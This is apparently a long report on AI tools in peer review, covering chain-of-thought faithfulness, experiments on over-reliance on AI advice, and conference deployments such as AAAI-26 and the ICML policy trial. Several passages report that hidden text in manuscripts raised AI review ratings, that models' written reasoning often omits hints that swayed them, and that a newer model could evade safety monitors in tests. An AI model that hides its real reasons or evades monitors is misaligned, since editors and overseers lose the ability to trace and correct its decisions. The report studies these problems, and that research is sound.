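The causes of a model's review matter even if every statement in it is true, because most manuscripts have both strengths and weaknesses, and the reviewer chooses which to emphasise. Suppose two manuscripts each have a clever design and a small sample, and the author's university influences the model's ratings. The model might describe one as "a clever design, despite the modest sample" and the other as having "a sample too small to support its conclusions". Both statements would pass a check against the manuscripts, and neither review would mention the university.

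Text hidden in manuscripts has also raised the ratings in AI reviews, according to work cited in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025). An editor may therefore not see what caused a recommendation, even with the manuscript in front of her.

### Can written reasoning reveal the cause?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An editor could use it to trace a review to its grounds if it is faithful, meaning that it records what caused the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests one of the possible answers, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, it was one of the causes, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

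Language models' explanations often omit something that influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), however, describes evidence that the faithfulness of such explanations varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also cites a study, limited to one kind of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models.

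Researchers can also cut a model's written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the final answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the part they changed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that models may keep writing reasoning long after they have reached an answer. It also notes that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task.

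Some parts of a review may deserve more trust than others. A model probably has to write down intermediate steps to recalculate a statistic from a table, and a mistake in one of them would change the result. A verdict such as "not original enough" may not require written steps, so the reasoning that precedes it could more easily have had no influence on it. This is an inference from research on other tasks and would need to be tested on reviews.

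AI companies do not treat written reasoning as fully reliable. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company began releasing in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though mostly when instructed to in tests. The company has found no evidence that they hide reasoning inside ordinary text.

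OpenAI is concerned with misbehaviour rather than the reasons in a peer review, and monitorability isn't the same as faithfulness. A chain of thought can appear faithful while omitting the one factor that someone is looking for. But a company has little incentive to exaggerate this kind of weakness in its own product, so the admission is a good reason not to assume that newer models will be easier to trace. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent its design set. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

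### Changing the stated reason

An editorial office can learn more by testing a model's stated reason than by asking the model to elaborate on it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes such a test. The tester changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning, runs the model again, and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. The paper also proposes training models to pass this test, which would make their stated reasons more faithful.

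For the sleep manuscript, an analyst could edit the methods section so that both groups took the test in the morning, and change nothing else. She should run each version several times, since the model's answers vary. If the model recommends rejection in nine of ten runs on the original but only two of ten on the edited version, the time of testing influenced the recommendation. If rejections fall only to eight, the time of testing made little difference by itself. Another weakness may have been enough to produce the rejection, so she should also correct the other weaknesses the review names before concluding that its stated reasons were unfaithful.

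She can also change a detail that the review never mentions, such as the author's university. If rejections then fall from nine to four, she has found a probable cause. More runs would make her more certain. She needs the logged model version and instructions to run the test. The test can only find causes that somebody thinks to try, so a model that passes may still be responding to another detail.

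## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An editor can accept a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance). An explanation should help with both, because bad reasoning should help her recognize wrong advice, but a fluent explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger, mostly on tasks outside publishing, such as judging beer reviews, solving mazes and answering medical questions. These tasks have known right answers, so researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice.

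### Why acceptance is the wrong measure

A vendor may report that editors trust its tool more, and accept more of its recommendations, once the tool explains them. This is no evidence that the explanations work, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a tool advises on 100 decisions and is right about 80 of them. Each decision has only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. Suppose also that without explanations, people accept 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, and that with explanations, they accept 98% and 85%.

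| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 76 | 78.4 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| All advice accepted, of 100 | 90 | 95.4 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 76 + 6 = 82 | 78.4 + 3 = 81.4 |

When advice comes with explanations, people accept more of it and make slightly worse decisions. Accepting all the advice would give 80 correct decisions. By using their own judgement, people get two more right without explanations and 1.4 more with them.

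The number of correct decisions can mislead too. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, the explanations change the share of correct decisions by

0.03(1 − *w*) − 0.15*w*,

which is zero when *w* is one sixth. If the tool were right 90 times instead of 80, the same explanations would add 1.2 correct decisions, although people would still accept 85% of the wrong advice. An experiment therefore has to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Otherwise a good tool can hide the fact that people have stopped catching its mistakes.

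When there are more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. Alone, one of them gets 80% of images right and the other 50%. With the AI, they get 82% and 55%, because they have to sort the image themselves whenever the AI is wrong. Similarly, an editor who rejects an unsuitable reviewer still has to find a suitable one.

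### Early experiments

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but they tested AI systems that were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation can improve decisions just by persuading people to follow its advice.

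Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each group passed the screening and finished. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words or sentences that supported the recommendation. Participants who judged reviews earned a small sum for every correct decision and a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The AI got 84% of the reviews right, so they could not earn the bonus by always following it.

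On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, which was better than the AI alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation brought them to 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the other two tasks, the AI's advice also improved accuracy, and explaining it brought no significant further gain.

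For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages hid. For the book reviews, however, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these mistakes obvious and then learned to be careful.

They also tried presenting the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

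*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), where *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

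Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than explanations did. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment found both patterns using the same participant pool, the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. Working with the AI raised people's scores from 81% to 90% on photographs of birds and from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews, where the AI's own 73% was still higher. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, knowing the subject may protect an editor from wrong advice better than any explanation does.

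*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same researchers' earlier analysis. It used AI agents to collect experiments involving generative AI, and the latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allow the comparison). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation, which seems at first to favour explanations.

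This result is weak evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice. If explanations only persuaded people to follow an AI more accurate than they are, people would still do better than they do alone, as with the hotel reviews. The analysis was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments, and add that their own checks on the AI agents' work were small.

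### When an answer is cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, and accept wrong advice when checking isn't worth it, rather than because of an inescapable bias. They varied the effort and the benefit in a task where people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze.

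Fok and Weld use a similar maze to argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much faster than finding one, so even an AI that is often wrong can be useful.

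Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the writer liked the beer. For example, a review may praise the smell in its first sentence but condemn the taste in its last. If the AI highlights the first sentence and recommends "positive", the reader sees a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The path through the maze is useful even if the AI found the answer some other way and drew the path afterwards. An editor can likewise check a criticism against the manuscript, whatever led the model to make it. But even if an unfaithful explanation helps her decide, it can't be used to trace the recommendation to its cause.

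To support the hypothesis, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the 24 tasks where they judge that it did not, people with AI outperformed both in only three, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to achieve this without the explanation.

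The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing which ones had worked could have influenced their judgement. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed one of the five successes, a quiz experiment, among those where people with AI did not outperform the AI alone. Fok and Weld's list is a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but new experiments test it better.

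The maze example also shows some limits of explanations. Although a valid path proves that an exit exists, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If a maze has three exits and the AI recommends one as the nearest, drawing the path to it won't help much, because the person needs to compare it with the paths to the other two. An explanation for a suggested reviewer often has the same weakness. One relevant paper can confirm that he knows the subject, but the editor can't tell from it whether someone else knows it better.

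### Language models and their sources

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and many now add links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links separately. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional model that was wrong on half of them. The model gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The last column is calculated from the other two.

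| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Even without an explanation, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should do.

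Sources seem to support the verifiability hypothesis because a link makes an answer easier to check, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, most people kept the wrong answer even after opening a source. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

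People could check some of the wrong explanations without clicking. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the high acceptance rate for contradictory explanations suggests that many people didn't check them, even though doing so was easy.

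Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied a task closer to editorial work. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a language model, which the researchers described as a different AI that had checked the answer.

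The paper gives overall acceptance and accuracy, and these determine how often people accepted right and wrong answers if exactly 30% were wrong. In the group with explanations, people accepted 86.5% of all answers and judged 80.8% correctly. If *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers that they accepted, then

0.7*r* + 0.3*w* = 0.865 and 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.808.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6*w* − 0.3 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.60. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation.

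| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

These results show the pattern from the invented example in real people. The explanations produced the fastest judgements and the most trust, but people missed more than twice as many errors with them as with the whole article. The differences in overall accuracy are not statistically significant, so that row barely shows the problem. If only a tenth of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, the group with explanations would even have been the most accurate, with about 92% correct against 89% for the whole article and 84% for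 the paragraphs.

People who saw the paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain the evidence. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, the whole article gave the best results, though its advantage over the paragraphs was not significant.

The paragraphs and the explanations probably had different effects because their text came from different sources. Both were quick to read, so the effort of checking can't explain the difference. The paragraphs were taken word for word from the article, so they would not support a false statement about the study's location. The explanations came from a language model that the researchers had told to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Its output sometimes disputed a wrong answer but often argued for it. A tool whose model first recommends rejection and then writes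 the reasons works in much the same way.

### When doctors read the citations

The participants in those experiments had little knowledge of the subject and little at stake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology, most of them with at least four years' experience after their training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

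Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The experiment had no group without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from physicians reconsidering their answers. The table covers the cases where accepting or rejecting the advice could change the result.

| | A passage seemed to support the model | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
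| Physician wrong, model right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always kept their own answers when no passage seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but about two thirds gave up a correct answer when a passage did seem to support it.

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the supportive passages were not randomly assigned. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. A physician already inclined to agree may have rated the passage more generously, so her rating may partly reflect her decision rather than cause it. Chanda and colleagues accept that only an experiment that varies citation quality independently of whether the answer is correct could settle this.

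The check took little effort, and the study's figures also let us calculate how well it worked. Three physicians each rated the passages for 192 questions, 24 of which the model had answered wrongly. On 11 of those 24, a majority thought that at least one passage supported the model's answer, so the check missed nearly half of the errors. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer.

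The verifiability hypothesis therefore needs to be qualified, because making advice easier to check helps people reject wrong advice only if the check usually gives a different result when the advice is wrong. A path through a maze meets this condition fully, because a false path visibly hits a wall. A paragraph from the source meets it fairly well for a simple fact and less well for a medical judgement. A model's own justification often fails it, since the model can write an equally fluent one whether the answer is right or wrong.

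### Advice that comes late, or not at all

A designer can change when the advice appears instead of improving the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think for themselves, for example by having them commit to an answer or wait before they see the AI's. These features reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did.

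People did better with the systems that they liked and trusted less, so an office that judges a tool by its staff's satisfaction could easily remove the feature that most helps them catch errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Committing to an answer first does not completely protect people from wrong advice. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had chosen an answer before seeing the model's, and 15 of 23 still gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. They might have done so more often without committing first, but the experiment did not test this.

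A tool can also withhold the recommendation and supply only evidence. Fok and Weld describe systems that present evidence for and against several options, so the person still has to take an active part in the decision. Irons and colleagues see a similar distinction in their results. Gathering information for people usually helps them, but recommending a decision makes them less likely to notice errors. The paragraphs in their study only gathered information, while the language model also told people what to conclude.

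For the sleep manuscript, a triage tool could display the journal's scope statement beside the abstract without recommending desk rejection. The editor would then have no wrong recommendation to follow, but nobody has shown that this would improve triage. It would also take more of her time than a recommendation, and some editors would reject suitable papers, just as people shown three paragraphs rejected right answers.

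### From the laboratory to the editor's desk

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise makes people harder to mislead. Editors should have an advantage, since they know more about their subject than people recruited online know about South American populations. Expertise made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update people recruited for small online tasks gained less from AI than others did. The physicians were experts and still accepted wrong advice, mostly when it came with a passage that looked relevant. Expertise probably helps an editor most with papers in her own speciality, and a triage editor at a general psychology journal handles many papers outside it.

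Experts may also ignore advice. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in an average of only 34.2% of the cases where it was available, and research in which expert users gained little from it. Experiments that show the advice to every participant can't detect this neglect. Under-reliance may therefore be a bigger problem in an editorial office than in the laboratory, particularly with a tool that raises many false flags.

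Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. Participants spent about 17 seconds on a beer review and about a minute on each question in Kim and colleagues' study, while a proper check of a manuscript's statistics can take an afternoon. If people check only when it is worth the effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, an editor with forty submissions will check less than a participant with eight questions. But the editor also has more to lose from a mistake, at least if someone is likely to discover it.

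Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI. Editors get almost none of this feedback. An editor who wrongly rejects a paper may never find out, and even if another journal publishes it, that does not prove she was wrong.

Many editorial decisions have no known right answer, which is the main obstacle to applying these experiments to editorial work. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction between intellective and judgmental tasks from research on human groups. An intellective task, such as a mathematical puzzle, has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, while a judgmental task, such as deciding whether a painting is beautiful, does not. Checking whether two images match, whether the authors reported a sample size or whether both groups took the test at the same time is an intellective task, and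 the experiments apply to it fairly directly. Deciding whether a paper is original enough for the journal is a judgmental task, and no explanation can verify the answer.

The two are often combined in one recommendation. The editor of the sleep manuscript can confirm in a minute that the groups took the test at different times. This verifies the criticism, but not the recommendation to reject, which also depends on how serious the problem is and whether a revision could fix it. The physicians' results suggest that a true and relevant statement can make the conclusion attached to it look proven. Editors also have no answer key that would later show them the mistake.

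The definition of over-reliance is also hard to apply when there is no right answer. Fok and Weld criticise it even for tasks where the outcome is eventually known. Two people with identical records may apply for loans and receive the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. Judged by the outcome, a bank that followed the advice both times relied on it properly once and improperly once, although it could not have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the person followed the AI when it could be *expected* to do better than she would.

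That question suits editors better, but a journal needs a track record to answer it. Recorded outcomes provide that record for image flags. For judgements of originality, the journal can only compare the tool with a panel of experienced editors. Agreement would show that the tool matches the panel's opinions, including any bias the editors share, but not that those opinions are correct.

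## What has happened in real editorial work?

Since 2025, several large conferences have given AI-generated advice to reviewers and area chairs who were deciding on real papers. Unlike the participants in most laboratory experiments, these people knew the subject, and their decisions affected other researchers' careers. The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference that reviewed submissions from August to November 2025. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built and what participants thought of the results.

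### One AI review for every paper

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review was labeled, contained no score or recommendation, and didn't replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members and area chairs could read it when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could reply to it, and the committee could consult it again before the final decision.

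The system ran OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on each paper. It first converted the PDF into structured text, because the model had misread equations and tables in early tests. It then checked for different kinds of weakness in five stages, each using the findings of the earlier ones. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then wrote a draft, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered as a sponsor.

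To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The table gives the share of errors that each kind of review mentioned.

| What the stage examined | Planted errors | One simple prompt | That stage alone | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story: the problem and the claimed contribution | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
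| Evaluations: data, comparisons, statistics | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness: equations, proofs, algorithms | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance: relation to earlier work | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The final reviews missed about a third of the errors. In the significance row, the model found 82 errors at the dedicated stage, but the final reviews mentioned only 69. A chair who read only the final review would have had no sign that the system had dropped errors it had already found.

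The organisers saved the logs and output of every stage for auditing, so they could find out how the system arrived at a criticism. This is an unusually good record for editorial software. The conference's logs matter all the more because OpenAI kept no copy of the inputs or outputs, under an agreement that protects authors' confidentiality. The organisers have not released the exact prompts, because authors could use them to tailor papers to the model. An author who wants to know how the system arrived at a criticism therefore depends on the organisers to look it up. Even then, the logs would show what the model wrote at each stage, which may differ from what caused the criticism.

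A smaller model checked the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and details that might identify the authors, and the organisers inspected the reviews it flagged. The model never received the papers, so it could detect a missing list of weaknesses but not a misread table. The organisers checked the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found a mistake in only one, which attributed a real paper to the wrong venue.

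### What the participants said

The organisers surveyed authors, reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs, and received 5,834 responses. Each response concerned one review.

| Respondents | About an AI review | About a human review |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

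Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2), raising points they hadn't considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). They also thought that AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and made somewhat more technical errors than human reviews did. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

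Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than the committee did, but they had a reason unrelated to quality, since only the human reviews could recommend rejecting their papers. The people who rated the AI reviews also may not have been the same people who rated the human ones, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to answer.

Only 13.8% of reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs also agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. The survey can't show how much the reviews influenced anyone, so these figures are no reason to worry less that people will simply follow the software, or to be disappointed in how much it helps them.

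The 13.8% is based on at most 1,434 committee responses. Even if each response concerned a different paper, they would cover only about 6% of the papers that received an AI review. People chose whether to answer, which could bias the figure in either direction. Those who found the AI review striking may have been more likely to respond, while those who relied on it to save time may have been too busy or too embarrassed. Only 12 of the responses came from area chairs, so the survey has almost no data on the people whose recommendations mattered most.

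People also can't reliably report what influenced them. A chair who reads the AI review before forming an opinion has no earlier evaluation for it to change, so she can truthfully disagree with the statement even if the review shaped her whole opinion. Others may remember the AI's criticism as their own, or not want to admit that software changed their minds. Researchers who tested PaperTrail said they trusted the model less but still kept about as much of its text.

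The 13.8% would be hard to interpret even if every answer were accurate, because the survey doesn't separate good use of the AI review from over-reliance. Someone who changed her mind because the AI found a real mistake in a proof is in the same group as someone who did so because the AI misread a table.

A control group would have helped much more than a better questionnaire. Suppose the organisers had produced an AI review for each of 2,000 borderline papers but shown it to the chairs of a randomly chosen half. If the chairs accepted 500 of the 1,000 papers without a visible AI review and 430 of the others, the reviews would have reduced acceptances by about 70, whatever the chairs said about their influence. (A small part of such a difference could be chance.)

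The totals could match even if the AI reviews changed many decisions. If the reviews turned 70 acceptances into rejections and 70 rejections into acceptances, the chairs would still accept 500 papers in each half. To detect this, the organisers could check whether decisions agreed more closely with the AI reviews in the half where chairs saw them. They would need to generate a review for every paper, including those whose chairs would not see it. At AAAI-26, every chair could see the AI review, so there was no comparison group.

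### What the randomised trials tested

ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial of a different kind of help in 2025. After a reviewer submitted a report, an AI tool could suggest improvements to it. Thakkar and colleagues studied more than 20,000 reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revisions made the reviews longer, and assessors who did not know which reviews had received feedback found them more informative. In later surveys and interviews, reviewers welcomed the efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability.

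The trial is good evidence that AI can help people write clearer reviews. The reviewer writes her own report before she gets the feedback, so comparing the two versions also shows what she changed. But the tool commented on her review rather than giving its own verdict on the paper, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a reviewer or area chair would follow such a verdict if it were wrong.

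In 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, randomised its rules for using AI. Its strict policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% to the strict one.

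The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved to the strict policy and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

In a separate part of the trial, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned individual reviewers to a policy and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by only 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. However, many reviewers ignored the rules. In the conference's own survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a language model. The groups therefore differed less in their AI use than in their rules, so the similar scores don't show that AI use has no effect.

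The effect of actual use can be estimated roughly. If the policy affects scores only through AI use, the difference between the groups is the effect of AI use on a score multiplied by the difference in how many reviews involved it. An AI detector classified 48.2% of the strict group's reviews as human-written, compared with 35.4% of the permissive group's. On that evidence, AI was involved in an extra 12.8% of reviews, so the largest effect within the confidence interval is

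0.071 / 0.128 = 0.55 points.

In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the strict one reported using AI, a difference of 69 percentage points. With that difference, the same calculation gives a very different answer, about 0.10 points (0.071 / 0.69).

An effect of 0.10 points on a six-point scale would hardly matter, but 0.55 points could easily decide a borderline paper. The detector makes mistakes, and the survey relied on volunteers and included reviewers who had chosen their policy, so the true effect could lie between the two. Nobody can narrow the range much without knowing who used AI and for what, so a conference that can't trace AI use in its reviews also has trouble measuring its effects. The permissive policy allowed only help with reading and writing, so even a precise estimate would not show what happens when reviewers ask a model for its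 opinion.

An experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 comes closer. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a reviewer to work alone, consult a language model freely, or consult it with more structured guidance. The area chairs who assess the reviews don't know which condition each reviewer was in. The conference's system logs everything the reviewer and the model write to each other, so the researchers won't have to depend on reviewers' memories or AI-text detectors. They replace all names with random codes, which protects the reviewers but would prevent anyone from using the log to hold an individual reviewer to account.

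No results appear to be public yet, and no published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised whether reviewers or editors see an AI's review or score of a paper before they judge it. AI advice is now common, and such a trial would be the most direct test of its influence on editorial decisions.

### When the advice carries no label

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of referee reports show some AI use. These reviews reach the editor under a human reviewer's account, usually with a score, whereas the chairs at AAAI-26 knew which review came from software.

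*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares how well human and AI review scores predicted the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. With all the reviews combined, the figure was 88%. Human scores were still the better predictor among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, so the difference isn't just due to averages based on a single review.

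Area chairs may have recognised the AI reviews and given them less weight. Alternatively, the AI scores may have contained less information about the papers, which could have produced this pattern even if chairs treated all the reviews alike. The same work found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, which makes the second explanation plausible. A chair who can't identify AI reviews could also mistake two similar ones for the independent judgments of two experts who noticed the same weakness.

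### What area chairs wanted from their tools

In August and September 2023, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs at ICLR. They showed them sketches of four possible tools:

- Argument labels marked each point in a review by subject and by whether it was positive or negative.
- A conformity score rated each review for clarity, consistency and tone.
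- A generated summary grouped the points on which reviewers agreed and disagreed.
- A context view linked each criticism to the relevant part of the paper and to the author's reply.

Most of the area chairs liked the argument labels, which did some of the sorting they already did by hand. Twelve saw value in the summary and twelve in the context view. Only eight were enthusiastic about the conformity score, and it prompted the clearest demand for traceability. One area chair said, "I wanna know where these numbers came from." Others wanted a model they could interpret, or wanted to adjust the score to match their own view of a good review.

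Area chairs can check a label or a link against the text, but not a bare score. Some said they would use the score to decide how much weight to give each review, so an error in it could affect the decision without appearing in the letter to the author.

With adjustable scores, the same review could score 80 for one area chair and 55 for another if one values length and the other values technical detail. Each chair might understand her own score better than a standard one, but an auditor could not interpret either without a record of the settings.

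The area chairs also worried that a mislabelled sentence could lead to a wrong decision, and that people might count the points in a neat summary of strengths and weaknesses instead of weighing them. They suggested letting reviewers check a summary of their own comments, and requiring area chairs to edit the text before using it. One wanted any automated judgement to appear early in the process, so that more people could notice mistakes.

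How much these safeguards help would depend on who uses the tool. Some area chairs spent about ten minutes on a paper and others several hours. Fourteen took an active part and argued for promising papers, while others preferred to judge the reviewers' comments without adding their own opinions. A summary that omits a serious objection would do more harm when the area chair doesn't intend to read the paper.

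Arous and colleagues recruited their participants by emailing 540 people. All the participants were AI experts, so they may have been more alert to AI's faults than a typical journal editor. The interviews took place in 2023, when language models were much weaker, and participants saw only static pictures, so what they valued may differ from what they would use now. Their wish to know where a score comes from is probably still more relevant than their opinions of particular tools, because a score with no explanation is no easier to check now that models are stronger.

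Tools of this kind are now in use. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a pilot of software that flags possible problems in reviews. The organisers present its output only as suggestions, and warn that it can flag reviews that are fine and miss ones that aren't very good. Some area chairs in the interviews wanted something more basic, and seven thought software could take over chasing late or silent reviewers, which wouldn't require it to judge anything.

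### Are AI reviews better than human ones?

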